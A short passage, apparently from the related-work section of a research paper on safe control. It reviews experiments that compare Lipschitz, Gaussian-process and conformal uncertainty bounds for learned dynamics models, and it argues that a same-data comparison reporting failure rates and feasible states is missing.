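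Most published experiments cover only one kind of bound. Teutsch and colleagues and Reed and colleagues compare Gaussian-process bounds with each other, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compare ways of calibrating a conformal margin. The controller-tuning test by Fiedler and colleagues comes closest to comparing different kinds, and in it a Lipschitz bound was both safe and efficient. But that test supplied a valid Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function and did not involve a learned dynamics model.

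None of these papers compares the certificates that a Lipschitz bound, a Gaussian-process tube and a conformal margin produce from the same measurements. They also don't compare the bounds when the designer has to estimate the Lipschitz constant and the norm from those measurements. That comparison would be the most useful in practice, and it would have to report both how often each bound failed and how many states it made feasible.
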